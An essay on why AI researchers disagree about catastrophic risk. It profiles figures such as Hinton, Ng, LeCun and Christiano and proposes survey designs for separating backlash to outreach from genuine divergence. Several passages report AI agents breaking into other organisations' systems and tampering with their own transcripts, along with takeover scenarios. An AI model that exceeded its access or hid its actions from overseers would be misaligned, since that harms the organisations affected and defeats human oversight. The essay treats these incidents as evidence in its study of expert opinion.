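The best-known researchers who became worried about catastrophic risk in 2023 attribute the change to the models. Hinton, who had not signed the pause letter, has said that he changed his mind when he realised that digital systems might learn better than brains do, partly because identical copies can share what each has learned, and when he saw a Google model explain why a joke was funny.

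Bengio has said that he met the arguments about safety years before ChatGPT came out, partly through Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, but looked away from them until its release. He thinks this was partly because it is painful to believe that one's own work could do great harm. If he is right, the book had almost no visible effect on him for three years, then a large one once ChatGPT made its argument feel urgent. It is hard to say how much of that change was due to outreach, because without the book, ChatGPT might have impressed him but not frightened him.

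Ng is the clearest example of a skeptic whom the campaigns made more willing to talk. In June 2023, days after the extinction statement, he publicly asked to talk with people who could explain how AI might cause extinction. In a recorded discussion that followed, he and Hinton agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on risk, as climate scientists have on warming, and that today's models in some sense understand the world. But Ng wrote in The Batch that the arguments he had heard were frustratingly vague and amounted to "it could happen". By October he was accusing large companies of spreading fear to lobby for regulation.

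Over those five months, the campaigns made Ng more willing to engage, then apparently less. There is no sign that they changed his estimate of the risk, which was already close to zero. His later hostility is directed at people he thinks are acting in bad faith.

Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor who helped invent the attention mechanism used in modern language models, comes closer to the outreach explanation. He told VentureBeat in June 2023 that he was not a fan of effective altruism, which he saw as the force behind the talk of existential risk, and that Silicon Valley had too many people with a savior complex. He also said the subject drew attention away from AI's present harms. He expressed both dislike of the people warning about existential risk and disagreement with them, and he may not know himself whether one caused the other.

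People are bad at identifying the causes of their own opinions. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they praised the quality of the fabric, and nobody mentioned the position of the stockings.

Researchers who explain their views on AI may be doing something similar, and they also have reasons to prefer one explanation to another. A scientist can respectably say that evidence changed their mind, but not that they think superintelligence is safe because they found Yudkowsky insufferable. We should therefore expect self-reports to overstate the role of evidence and understate the roles of persuasion and irritation. The campaigners probably annoyed more researchers than the few who have complained about them.

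A dated statement made before an event is better evidence than a later explanation, because the speaker could not have known what would need explaining. By this standard, Horvitz did reverse his position, though he could have had many reasons for doing so. Hinton's 2015 interview supports his claim that his timelines shortened. Ng's position hardly changed.

The campaigns may also have changed who spoke. If the Center for AI Safety did make it easier for people to voice a concern they already had, worried statements would have increased in 2023 without anyone becoming more worried. Skeptics would also have spoken more without becoming more skeptical, since journalists who report an extinction warning will ask LeCun for the opposing view. The public argument could therefore have become much more polarized than researchers' opinions.

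### Openness and the dispute over remedies

On 31 October 2023, the day before the UK's AI Safety Summit opened, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its signatories included LeCun, Ng, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, Stella Biderman of the open research group EleutherAI, and Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face. They accepted that people can abuse open models, but rejected the idea that tight proprietary control is the only way to protect society. They argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer.

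Someone can agree with all of this and still think that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Schneier and Audrey Tang, who was then Taiwan's digital minister, signed both this statement and the extinction statement. Neither is a machine learning researcher, and a full comparison of the two lists of signatories would be stronger evidence. But their signatures show that people can support openness without dismissing the risk, at least in public.

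The list also includes people who don't sell open models, such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, known for her work on bias in facial recognition. Critics like her tend to worry about a few companies having power over the public. LeCun similarly fears centralized control because he expects AI to "mediate all of our information diet" (quoted in TVW).

Mozilla went further in 2024, when the US Commerce Department asked for comments on open models. It joined the Center for Democracy and Technology and others in a letter urging the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" about regulating the publication of such models. Mozilla (2024) also promised to answer claims of "unknown unknown" security risks, which some people cited as grounds for restricting access. Mozilla was disputing an argument about risk as well as a proposed remedy. The dispute is partly about who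 bears the burden of proof. A cautious person will want to hold back a model with unknown dangers until someone has looked for them, while a defender of openness will say that the same reasoning would justify restricting almost any software.

California's Senate Bill 1047 led researchers to take public positions later that year. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. It would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. It would also have made them liable if they had not taken reasonable care and a model contributed to mass casualties or a similar disaster. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a letter supporting it.

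Opponents objected to the bill's approach, to the claims of existential risk behind it, or to both. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who built the image database behind the deep learning boom, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would harm open-source developers, universities and small companies. She said she wanted AI governance and did not argue that catastrophe was impossible. LeCun made both objections, writing that the whole effort rested on an illusion of existential risk spread by a few deluded think tanks. Ng mainly argued that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI and leave the general technology alone.

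Critics of the bill had complained that nobody can shut down a copy of a model that someone else has downloaded. Its author, the state senator Scott Wiener, amended the shutdown requirement to cover only copies in the developer's control, but kept the bill's argument about risk. LeCun, Ng and Li still opposed the bill. This could mean that openness was never their main reason, but the amendment removed only part of the threat to open models, because their developers would still have faced some liability for what others did with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

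The open-source explanation requires people's estimates of the risk to go up or down with the proposed remedy, and nothing in this record shows that. The timing also counts against it for its two most prominent examples, Ng and LeCun. Ng made his remark about Mars, and LeCun wrote about evolution and motives, years before any government proposed to restrict open weights. It is much more plausible that the threat of restrictions made them more outspoken. LeCun already thought the danger was imaginary, and after 2023 he also saw people using it to justify rules against something he valued.

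### What a purely evidential dispute would predict

A small calculation shows why a dramatic event might not bring researchers into agreement, even if they disagree only because they weigh evidence differently and not because of grudges, salaries or loyalties.

Suppose one researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.1%. Both agree that a break-in by AI agents is three times as likely in a world where AI is heading for catastrophe as in one where it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds of catastrophe by three after a break-in. The first researcher's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. The second's probability rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%. Although they agree about the evidence, the gap between their estimates grows from about 10 percentage points to about 25.

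A widening gap after an incident is therefore not evidence of bad faith on either side. If the dispute is about evidence, researchers who interpret an event the same way should change their risk estimates in the same direction. Those who don't change their estimates should have a reason to think the event was as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous, and that reason should constrain how they interpret the next event. Who reports an event should matter only as far as it affects whether the report is likely to be true. Worried researchers should lower their estimates after reassuring evidence as readily as skeptics raise theirs after alarming evidence.

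The second half of 2025 was a small test of this kind for worried researchers. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people that August, and talk of a bubble dominated discussion of the industry. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". That winter, Garrison Lovely interviewed Hinton, Bengio and Russell for *MIT Technology Review* and found them still worried (Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces the interviews). They may have been stubborn, or they may reasonably have thought that one weak product launch was weak evidence about the next ten years. Lovely had also sought out people known for being worried, so the interviews would miss anyone who had quietly stopped worrying.

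### The skeptics after the break-ins

Hugging Face was the first case. Between late July and mid-September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems, according to the Financial Express. These disclosures make an unusually good natural experiment because the companies reported the incidents against their own commercial interest, and accepting the reports did not require trusting campaigners.

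The leading skeptics did not change their views. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the incidents and called them "totally preventable", according to Constantin. In the same interview, he said that followers of effective altruism inside the labs suffer from a "paranoia" that leads them to make poor decisions. But he had been making the same technical argument since 2019, and it still makes sense without his dislike of the people involved.

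Speaking in New Delhi in October, Ng called the attack on Hugging Face a set of "engineering problems to be solved" and credited OpenAI with taking the security of its agents more seriously (NDTV Profit, *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'*, 2026). He compared AI to aviation, where nobody controls an airplane perfectly, but engineers have found and fixed faults for so long that flying is now quite safe. He also said that nobody blames the hammer when someone dents a wall with it, and warned that companies have an incentive to blame "my rogue AI" for harm that they should answer for themselves.

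If Ng's aviation comparison holds, serious incidents per hour of agents' work should fall as labs fix the faults, as crashes per flight did. If the rate stays flat or rises while the labs are trying hard, he will need a different comparison. Bengio and Hinton would reply that the comparison already fails, because an airplane doesn't look for ways around its safety checks, and engineers learned from crashes that didn't endanger humanity as a whole. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents in the July incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which is also a problem for the hammer comparison. LeCun and Ng could answer that the agents did this to complete the task people had set them.

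Mark Zuckerberg was also consistent. In 2017 he called doomsday talk about AI "pretty irresponsible". His manifesto of August 2026, which played down the danger, came out after the Hugging Face break-in and in the same month that Meta disclosed its own. Asianet Newsable reports that in September he argued that competition and legal liability already give labs enough reason to be careful without a coordinated slowdown. This argument is mostly about the remedy, and someone who put the risk at 5% could also make it. Zuckerberg does not seem to have given his own estimate.

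All three men had public positions to defend, and if less famous skeptics changed their minds privately, that would not appear in this record.

### Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano did change his position, though he was not a skeptic to begin with. He wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016, and Chivers calls him a longstanding believer in the risk. In April 2023 he published a 22% estimate of the probability of an AI takeover. That autumn he gave a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040, which Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, described as "relatively modest timelines".

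Christiano issued his warning of a "meaningful risk" in September 2026, a day after joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and presented it as something he "now" believed. Raj reports his reasons in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He thought AI might soon automate AI research completely, which could bring more progress in algorithms within six months than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also thought current training methods could reward agents for seeking power and hiding what they do, and that the recent incidents meant this was no longer just a theory.

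In November 2026, Christiano saw about a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow a government would exist within a year, according to Zvi (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He thought that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, a takeover would be "something like a coin flip", in the words of Wiblin's introduction to Christiano's lectures (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

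Christiano's timelines have become much shorter, going from 15% within about seven years to about 33% within one, although the two forecasts may not describe quite the same kind of system. It is less clear that he now thinks powerful AI is more dangerous once it exists. The 22% estimate covered all the ways the world might develop AI, while the estimate of even odds assumes that it does so recklessly, so a person could have held both at once. Zvi thinks Christiano might have outlined much the same scenario in 2016 "except for the timing".

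Christiano is about as good an example of the timelines explanation as one person can be. He cited capabilities and incidents as his reasons, he already accepted the basic argument, and his stated risk rose as his timeline shortened. He joined OpenAI's board just before he spoke, but he criticized the industry, including OpenAI, in the same statement.

He also thought the agents' attack in the July incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents had not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Skeptics such as LeCun and Ng would presumably agree that these two steps were missing, but would say that these are the steps that matter.

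### The intelligence explosion paper

The September 2026 paper has 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Horvitz, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity. LeCun did not take part, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

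Most of the people on the list with a public record on the issue had already expressed concern before the incidents. Seven of the 22 had co-written a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks, and two more, Horvitz and the Turing Award winner Andrew Barto, had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Several of the rest had worked on the governance of advanced AI for years. Dawn Song, one of the seven, signed the 2023 statement as a Berkeley professor and is now a vice-president for AI research at Meta, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*. She remains concerned, although Meta's chief executive thinks such concerns are overstated. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was not a new convert either when he gave his warning that autumn, since he had coauthored a paper in March 2025 on superintelligence as a threat to national security.

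The authors don't all fear the same thing. When the *Science* article appeared, Philip Torr of Oxford named surveillance and control of society by governments and industry as one of the biggest immediate risks, and said he believed AI's benefits would outweigh its downsides if people proceeded carefully (University of Oxford (2024)). His concern resembles LeCun's fear of centralized control. Torr and LeCun are usually placed on opposite sides of the debate, but part of the difference between them is in what they are willing to sign.

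The paper is a good example of a dispute about evidence, because Chan and colleagues state what would prove them wrong. Their central quantity is *r*, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort behind it doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more researchers, since the same computers can run more copies. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement produces enough extra research to make the next round faster, but if it is below 1, the growing difficulty of finding good ideas outpaces the growth of the workforce and progress fades.

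Chan and colleagues use estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, based on past data, that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of *r* rest on little data and simple models. Nobody knows whether experiments need computing power in proportion to the size of the largest models. If they do, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Long training runs and tasks that are hard to automate could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues think that gains from automation have not yet crossed the threshold, though newer systems are probably getting close.

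A skeptic could accept every number in the paper and still doubt its conclusion, which makes the paper a better basis for argument than an open letter. LeCun's view that progress is gradual and happens in many areas at once implies that one of these bottlenecks will hold. Deciding the question would take data on how companies divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and on how much research their systems really do. Mainly the companies themselves have these data, and Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on both. Until outsiders can see the figures, academics who distrust the labs and researchers who work in them will go on judging different evidence, and their dispute can last a long time even if neither side is reacting against the other.

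## Study designs that could separate reaction from independent divergence

Nobody can observe independent divergence directly, because that would require rerunning the spring of 2023 without the pause letter. Statisticians call the missing version of events a counterfactual. Asha's and Tomas's opinions were easy to divide into reaction and divergence only because both people are invented, so the example could include both versions of their year. A study of real researchers has to find people whose opinions can stand in for the counterfactual.

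A before-and-after comparison would mix the campaign's effect with that of new models and incidents. Comparing researchers who saw the campaign with those who didn't could also mislead, because people who follow campaigners online, even to argue with them, probably had stronger opinions to begin with.

### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons by subtracting one group's change from the other's over the same period. For example, a survey could record the share of researchers in each group who put catastrophic risk below 1%, before and after a campaign.

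| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the campaign | 30% | 42% | +12 |
| Not exposed | 28% | 36% | +8 |

The estimated effect of the campaign is:

(42 − 30) − (36 − 28) = 12 − 8 = 4 points

This comparison assumes that, without the campaign, the exposed researchers would have changed as much as the unexposed ones did. On that assumption, 8 of the 12 points would have come anyway and exposure to the campaign accounts for the other 4.

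The assumption, which statisticians call parallel trends, is that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the campaign. Nobody can check this directly, but earlier surveys can make it more or less believable. If they show that the share had risen 3 points more in the exposed group over an equally long period before the campaign, then the campaign probably caused only 1 of the 4 points. A study therefore needs at least two measurements before the campaign starts.

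The 4 points are also a net figure. If the campaign frightened some researchers out of the group below 1% and annoyed a larger number into it, the two movements partly cancel. A survey should therefore also report the share above a higher threshold, such as 25%. If both shares grow faster among exposed researchers, the campaign has probably persuaded some people and put off others. Even then, the 4 points would include people who read the letter calmly and found its argument weak, and distinguishing them from people who took offence would require a different study.

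"Unexposed" researchers may also hear about a campaign from colleagues. If half of them did, and reacted just as the exposed researchers did, the subtraction would capture only half of the effect, so the measured 4 points would mean a real effect of 8. If all of them did, the comparison would show no effect, however large the real one was. This is a serious problem for studying the 2023 extinction statement, which was news around the world.

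### Why the existing surveys are too small

To compare two groups whose shares are both near *p*, a common rule of thumb for the number of people in each group is:

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups. A sample of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. For a 4-percentage-point gap near 35%, the formula gives 16 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.04² = 2,275 people per group.

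Difference-in-differences on separate samples needs more respondents because it uses four samples, each with its own random error. This doubles the variance of the result, so each sample has to be twice as large, at about 4,550 people, or 18,200 in total. The latest Expert Survey had 1,580 respondents. To reach 9,100 in a single wave, Grace's team would have needed replies from nearly half of the 19,874 people they emailed, but only about 10% replied. At about $50 per respondent, paying for two such waves would cost $910,000.

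If the true effect is only 1 point, each sample would need to be 16 times as large, or 72,800 people, which is more than three times as many as the team emailed.

The 35% share in the example is probably too high for the real field. The 25th percentile of answers in 2024 was 1%, so at most a quarter of respondents answered below 1%. If the share were 20%, each of the four samples would need 3,200 people, twice the size of the whole 2024 wave.

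The survey was run both before and after the 2023 campaigns, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Even if each wave had split evenly into exposed and unexposed groups and everyone had answered the same question, the comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 11 points or more.

Sorting the respondents into exposed and unexposed would be harder still. *A Machine-Learning-Compatible Omnibus Test for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2026), a statistics paper that covers this kind of data, gives each person one label for the period and another for the group. Nobody surveyed in 2022 could have said whether they would read a letter in 2023, so the group label has to be something that exists in both periods, such as country, subfield or employer. The Expert Survey's question about how much thought people have given to smarter-than-human machines would make a poor group label,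 because a campaign could itself make people think about them.

The polls that followed the incidents of summer 2026 are much smaller. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October, and 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The margin of error on that share is about 9 points either way. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. The highest estimates, 60–80%, came from three mathematics professors at one Gothenburg university, who made up 6% of the sample.

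### Asking the same people again

A survey team can ask its earlier respondents the same questions again. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues began a new survey in late 2019 and contacted all 352 people who had answered the 2016 Expert Survey. Of these, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 to their earlier answers. The year by which these 49 expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076.

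Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a fresh sample of conference authors, whose forecast of 2060 was close to the full 2016 sample's 2058. Comparing only these two samples would suggest that expectations were stable, but the forecasts of the people the team could follow moved by 14 years. That shift was not statistically significant, and the fresh sample was asked about a slightly less capable machine, so the contrast may not be real.

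Surveying the same people twice takes fewer respondents than drawing a new sample for each wave. *Doubly Robust Difference-in-Differences Estimators* (2018) proves that panel data allow more precise estimates than separate samples do. A person's fixed habits, such as always answering in round numbers, cancel out when the analysis uses only changes. If answers in the two waves correlated at 0.7, which is a guess, each group would need about 1,365 people surveyed twice instead of two separate samples of 4,550 people each.

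More importantly, re-contacting the same people can reveal whether skeptics have become less likely to reply. Suppose the real share of exposed researchers giving an estimate below 1% rises from 30% to 42%, as in the example, but the campaign also makes these skeptics reply to surveys at three-quarters of the rate of everyone else. The survey would find 35%. The exposed group's share would seem to have risen by 5 points, against 8 for the unexposed group, so the campaign would appear to have reduced skepticism. Nobody would notice the error with separate samples, but a team that re-contacts people knows what the missing ones said last time and can check whether skeptics left at a higher rate.

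Zhang and colleagues checked demographics in this way. Of those who replied the second time, 14% had taken their undergraduate degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the team considered several characteristics together. It could still matter, because respondents educated in Asia gave a higher median risk in 2023.

The main flaw of re-contacting is that it shows whose views changed but not why, since everyone in the panel was around for the same models and letters. The study would also need a measure of exposure. Asking people afterwards which campaigns they noticed is a poor measure, because people irritated by a letter are more likely to remember it.

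It is also too late to learn much about 2023 this way, because only the 1,090 people who answered in 2016 or 2022 gave an estimate before that year's letters. If 24% of them replied, as in Zhang's study, the sample would be about 260, enough to detect only effects of about 13 points or more. The design is much better suited to the next campaign. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 to its monthly panel in April and May 2026, as described in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

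### Campaigns that arrive at different times

When a policy reaches different places on different dates, economists can compare the places it has reached with those it hasn't. *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences* (2021) uses school turnaround programmes and new laws as examples, and gives formulas for the sample sizes needed, whether a study follows the same people or draws new ones each time. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) distinguishes comparison groups that are never treated from those not yet treated. For outreach, places not yet reached are probably the better comparison, since a country or department that campaigners never approach is likely to be unusual.

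If outreach causes a backlash, the share of researchers who put the risk below 1% should jump in each place soon after the campaign arrives there. A single jump could coincide with the release of a new model, but the same jump in eight places on eight different dates would be hard to explain any other way.

The 2023 letters are unsuitable because they went online everywhere at once. Comparing subfields doesn't help much. Language model researchers probably paid more attention to the letters than robotics researchers did, but they were also the first to understand what GPT-4 could do, so a comparison would have trouble separating the effect of the letters from the effect of that evidence.

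California's Senate Bill 1047 is a more promising case. The campaigns for and against it were concentrated in one state during 2024, and the Expert Survey has waves from 2023 and December 2024. If Grace's team knows where its respondents work, it could compare the change in Californian researchers' views with the change in others'. The Californian sample would be small, though, and any difference could be a reaction to the proposed rules rather than to the tone of the campaigns.

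Outreach organisations could also create the differences in timing. A group that plans to give talks at 40 university departments can't visit them all in one month, so it could choose the order at random and survey all 40 before, during and after the tour. This would cost little beyond the survey.

The main flaw in this design is that people in the same place share influences, so each new respondent there adds less information. Suppose a study has 1,500 respondents, 50 in each of 30 countries, and 2% of the variation in their answers comes from things that affect a whole country that year, such as a national scandal involving AI. The sample would then give about as much information as 1,500 / (1 + 49 × 0.02) ≈ 760 independent respondents. Campaign groups may also go first to places where opinion is already moving. Choosing the order at random would solve that problem, but researchers in different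 departments would still talk to each other.

### Randomizing the tone and the messenger

An experiment doesn't need to assume parallel trends, because participants are assigned their reading at random. One group of machine learning researchers would read an argument for catastrophic risk that accuses the field of recklessness. Another would read the same argument in neutral language, and a control group would read something unrelated.

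The control group is essential because people can discount an argument without reacting against it. A researcher who distrusts a campaign organisation may reasonably give its argument no weight and keep her estimate unchanged. In a backlash, her estimate ends up lower than if she had read nothing. Without the control group, the study would show only that the accusing version led to lower estimates than the neutral one, which would be true in both cases.

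To test the effect of the messenger, the experiment would show readers the same text under different names. The organisers could do this without deception by finding a short argument that both a campaigner and a respected machine learning researcher are willing to sign, and showing each reader only one signature.

Comparing two versions on the share below 1% takes the same 2,275 people per version as before. If each person gave an estimate before and after reading, and the two estimates correlated at 0.8, about 910 per version would be enough. Three versions would then need 2,730 people, just under the size of the 2023 Expert Survey. The drawback is that someone who has just typed "5" may type it again to look consistent. Testing whether an accusing tone does more harm when it comes from a disliked messenger would take about four times as many people, if that extra harm is as large as the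 effect of tone itself.

The Expert Survey would be a natural place to run this experiment, since AI Impacts explains that it already gives most of its questions to randomly chosen groups of between 5% and 50% of respondents. But an accusing passage in the middle of the questionnaire could permanently drive away some respondents, so a separate sample would be safer.

A study that presents accusatory essays to thousands of researchers is also a form of outreach, so if the accusations do backfire, the study would cause some of the damage it is meant to measure. Using essays that are already famous would limit this, although many participants would have read them before.

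The experiment would still cover only one reading, by people who agreed to take part. To learn about those who refuse, Grace has suggested paying some randomly chosen people much more than $50. If the people brought in by the extra money answered 0% much more often than the rest, this would give the first good estimate of how many skeptics the surveys miss. Grace also ran an informal trial of the sender's name in 2022. A proper one would assign the name at random and compare the answers as well as the response rates.

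### Topics that no campaign touched

A survey can include questions on a subject that campaigners have not addressed, much as a medical trial uses a placebo to find out how much patients would have changed without the drug. If exposed researchers have become more skeptical of everything people say about AI, their answers to these questions should shift as well.

Suppose the share who think AI will never write a bestselling novel rises by 3 points more among exposed researchers than among unexposed ones. Subtracting this from the 4-point gap on catastrophic risk leaves 1 point. This triple difference gives the same correction as the earlier surveys in the first example but doesn't need them, so it is useful when a campaign begins before anyone has thought of measuring opinion.

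The placebo question has to be sensitive to everything except the campaign, which rules out some obvious candidates, such as inequality. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that around 70% of respondents to the 2024 Expert Survey thought AI's effect on inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. But critics of the extinction warnings often say that the warnings draw attention away from present harms. A researcher who disliked the warnings might rate inequality higher in response, which would make the campaign's effect look larger than it was.

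Questions about technical milestones make cleaner placebos. Zhang and colleagues found that the expected date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034 between 2016 and 2019, while the date for machine intelligence barely changed, so researchers evidently don't shift all their forecasts together. Questions about disasters unrelated to AI are another option. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel for the chance of a catastrophe from any cause and the chance of one caused by AI. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts these at 15% and 10% by 2100. The risk from causes other than AI could serve as the placebo, because machine learning researchers aren't blamed for disasters such as pandemics.

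Irritated researchers may give lower answers to every question that sounds related to the campaigners' concerns, including the placebo. Subtracting the placebo would then remove part of the real effect. It can also add noise, since it makes the result more precise only if a person's answers to the two questions correlate above 0.5. But the design adds only a question or two to an existing survey, provided that the team picks the placebo before seeing the results.

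### Dated writing

A new survey can't measure what researchers thought in 2015, but their papers, blog posts, talks and social media posts from that year still exist. A study could select, say, 500 machine learning researchers without looking at their opinions, collect everything they have written about AI risk, and have a language model rate how seriously each text treats the risk. Koçak and colleagues used models in a similar way on podcast interviews. Many texts per person could show how each person's view was changing before and after a campaign.

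The order of events would help distinguish the two explanations. If outreach pushed researchers towards dismissing the risk, they should complain about the campaigners first and become more dismissive afterwards. If they reached their view on other grounds, they should raise technical objections from the start.

But researchers choose what to write about, and most have never published anything about extinction. A study should therefore count silence as an outcome, to distinguish a change in who speaks from a change of opinion. Writing required of everyone would avoid this problem, but little exists. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to discuss the broader impact of their papers, but it replaced the requirement with a checklist a year later.

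A language model that recognizes a passage as LeCun's may rate it by his reputation rather than its content, so the team should remove names and dates before the model reads the texts, and have people check a sample. This is the easiest of the five designs to start, because the texts are public and nobody has to agree to answer a questionnaire.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the pattern each explanation would produce if it alone accounted for the disagreement. Several explanations probably contribute, so a real study would find a mixture of these patterns.

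| Explanation | Asking the same people again | Staggered campaigns | Randomized tone and messenger | Placebo topics | Dated writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manner of outreach | Estimates fall most among people who had contact with campaigners | Share below 1% jumps soon after each arrival | Accusing version or disliked messenger lowers estimates below the control group's | Gap opens on catastrophic risk only | Complaints about campaigners come before firmer dismissals |
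| Commercial incentives | Estimates shift after a change of job or the sale of shares | No jump, unless the campaign threatens employers' profits | Tone makes no difference | Similar gaps on other topics that affect profits, such as copyright | Views change after job moves |
| Loyalty to open source | Open-model developers lower their estimates after someone proposes restrictions | Jump follows proposed rules, with or without a campaign | Estimates rise if the text promises to leave open release alone | Similar gap on any other risk that people cite against open models | Views harden when bills appear |
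| Disciplinary training | Gap between fields stays constant | No jump | Engineers respond to test results and ignore abstract argument, whatever the tone | Same gap between fields on other speculative risks | Differences appear in people's earliest writing |
| Timelines | Risk estimates move with the person's own forecast dates | All places move together after major models | Tone makes no difference; fixing the date closes the gap | Similar gap on other forecasts of AI progress | Forecast dates shift before views on risk |
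| Disagreement on the merits | Estimates move with answers to technical cruxes | All places move together after informative incidents | Better arguments do better, whoever signs them | Gap appears wherever the same disputed premise matters | Technical reasons come first and stay consistent |

Staggered campaigns are good for detecting a reaction to outreach but poor for telling the other explanations apart, because finding no jump after a campaign would fit training, timelines and the merits of the arguments equally well. Surveying the same people again can separate the influence of money from that of timelines, if the survey also records their employers and forecast dates, but it gives only weak evidence of a campaign's effect.

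Messenger effects are the easiest to misread. A text that persuades researchers more under Hinton's name than under a campaigner's would fit either explanation, because someone who cares only about the merits may still learn more from a trusted expert than from a stranger. It would be much harder to explain on the merits alone if researchers gave lower risk estimates than the control group when the campaigner signed the text, but not when Hinton signed the same text.

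The table has 30 cells, so a team that chose its comparisons after seeing the results could find support for almost any of the explanations. The team should publish in advance which groups it will compare and which pattern would count against each explanation. Zhang and colleagues published such a plan. When they later preferred a different way of combining forecasts, they reported the change and also ran the planned method.

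### Data that researchers could reanalyse now

A first study could use the existing answers to the Expert Survey. In December 2024 AI Impacts released a reanalysis of the 2023 wave with open-source code. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the date forecasts from the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves, which required judgments about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. The risk questions are easier to analyse because each answer is a single number. For each wave, a researcher could count the NeurIPS and ICML authors who answered 0%, below 1%, and 25% or more, and break down the counts by region of study.

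Zhang's survey would add a point between 2016 and 2022. The median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% again in 2022. Part of that dip may come from the different definition of machine intelligence, but it suggests how much the median can change without a campaign like the one in 2023. Zhang and colleagues also asked the question of the people they re-contacted. If enough of them had answered it in 2016, their replies would show how much individuals change their risk estimates over three years without such a campaign. Evidence of a backlash would need to show a larger change than that.

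A few readers in Field's reading test could have reacted strongly even though the average shift was small. Counting those who became much less concerned after each excerpt would show whether they did, but with so few readers the count could only suggest what a larger experiment should look for.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey wave on major risks closed on 10 June 2026, before the summer's break-ins. It also closed two days before the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Asking the panel again would therefore measure the combined effect of everything since June, not the break-ins alone.

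The wave can separate the effect of timelines from other influences because the panel estimated risk at different speeds of progress. The median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who holds those estimates and thinks the two scenarios equally likely, ignoring anything in between, should give 6% overall. If the summer's events convinced her that rapid progress is 80% likely, but didn't change her estimate for either scenario, she should now give 8.4%. If those estimates have changed too, shorter timelines can't fully explain the change in her overall estimate.
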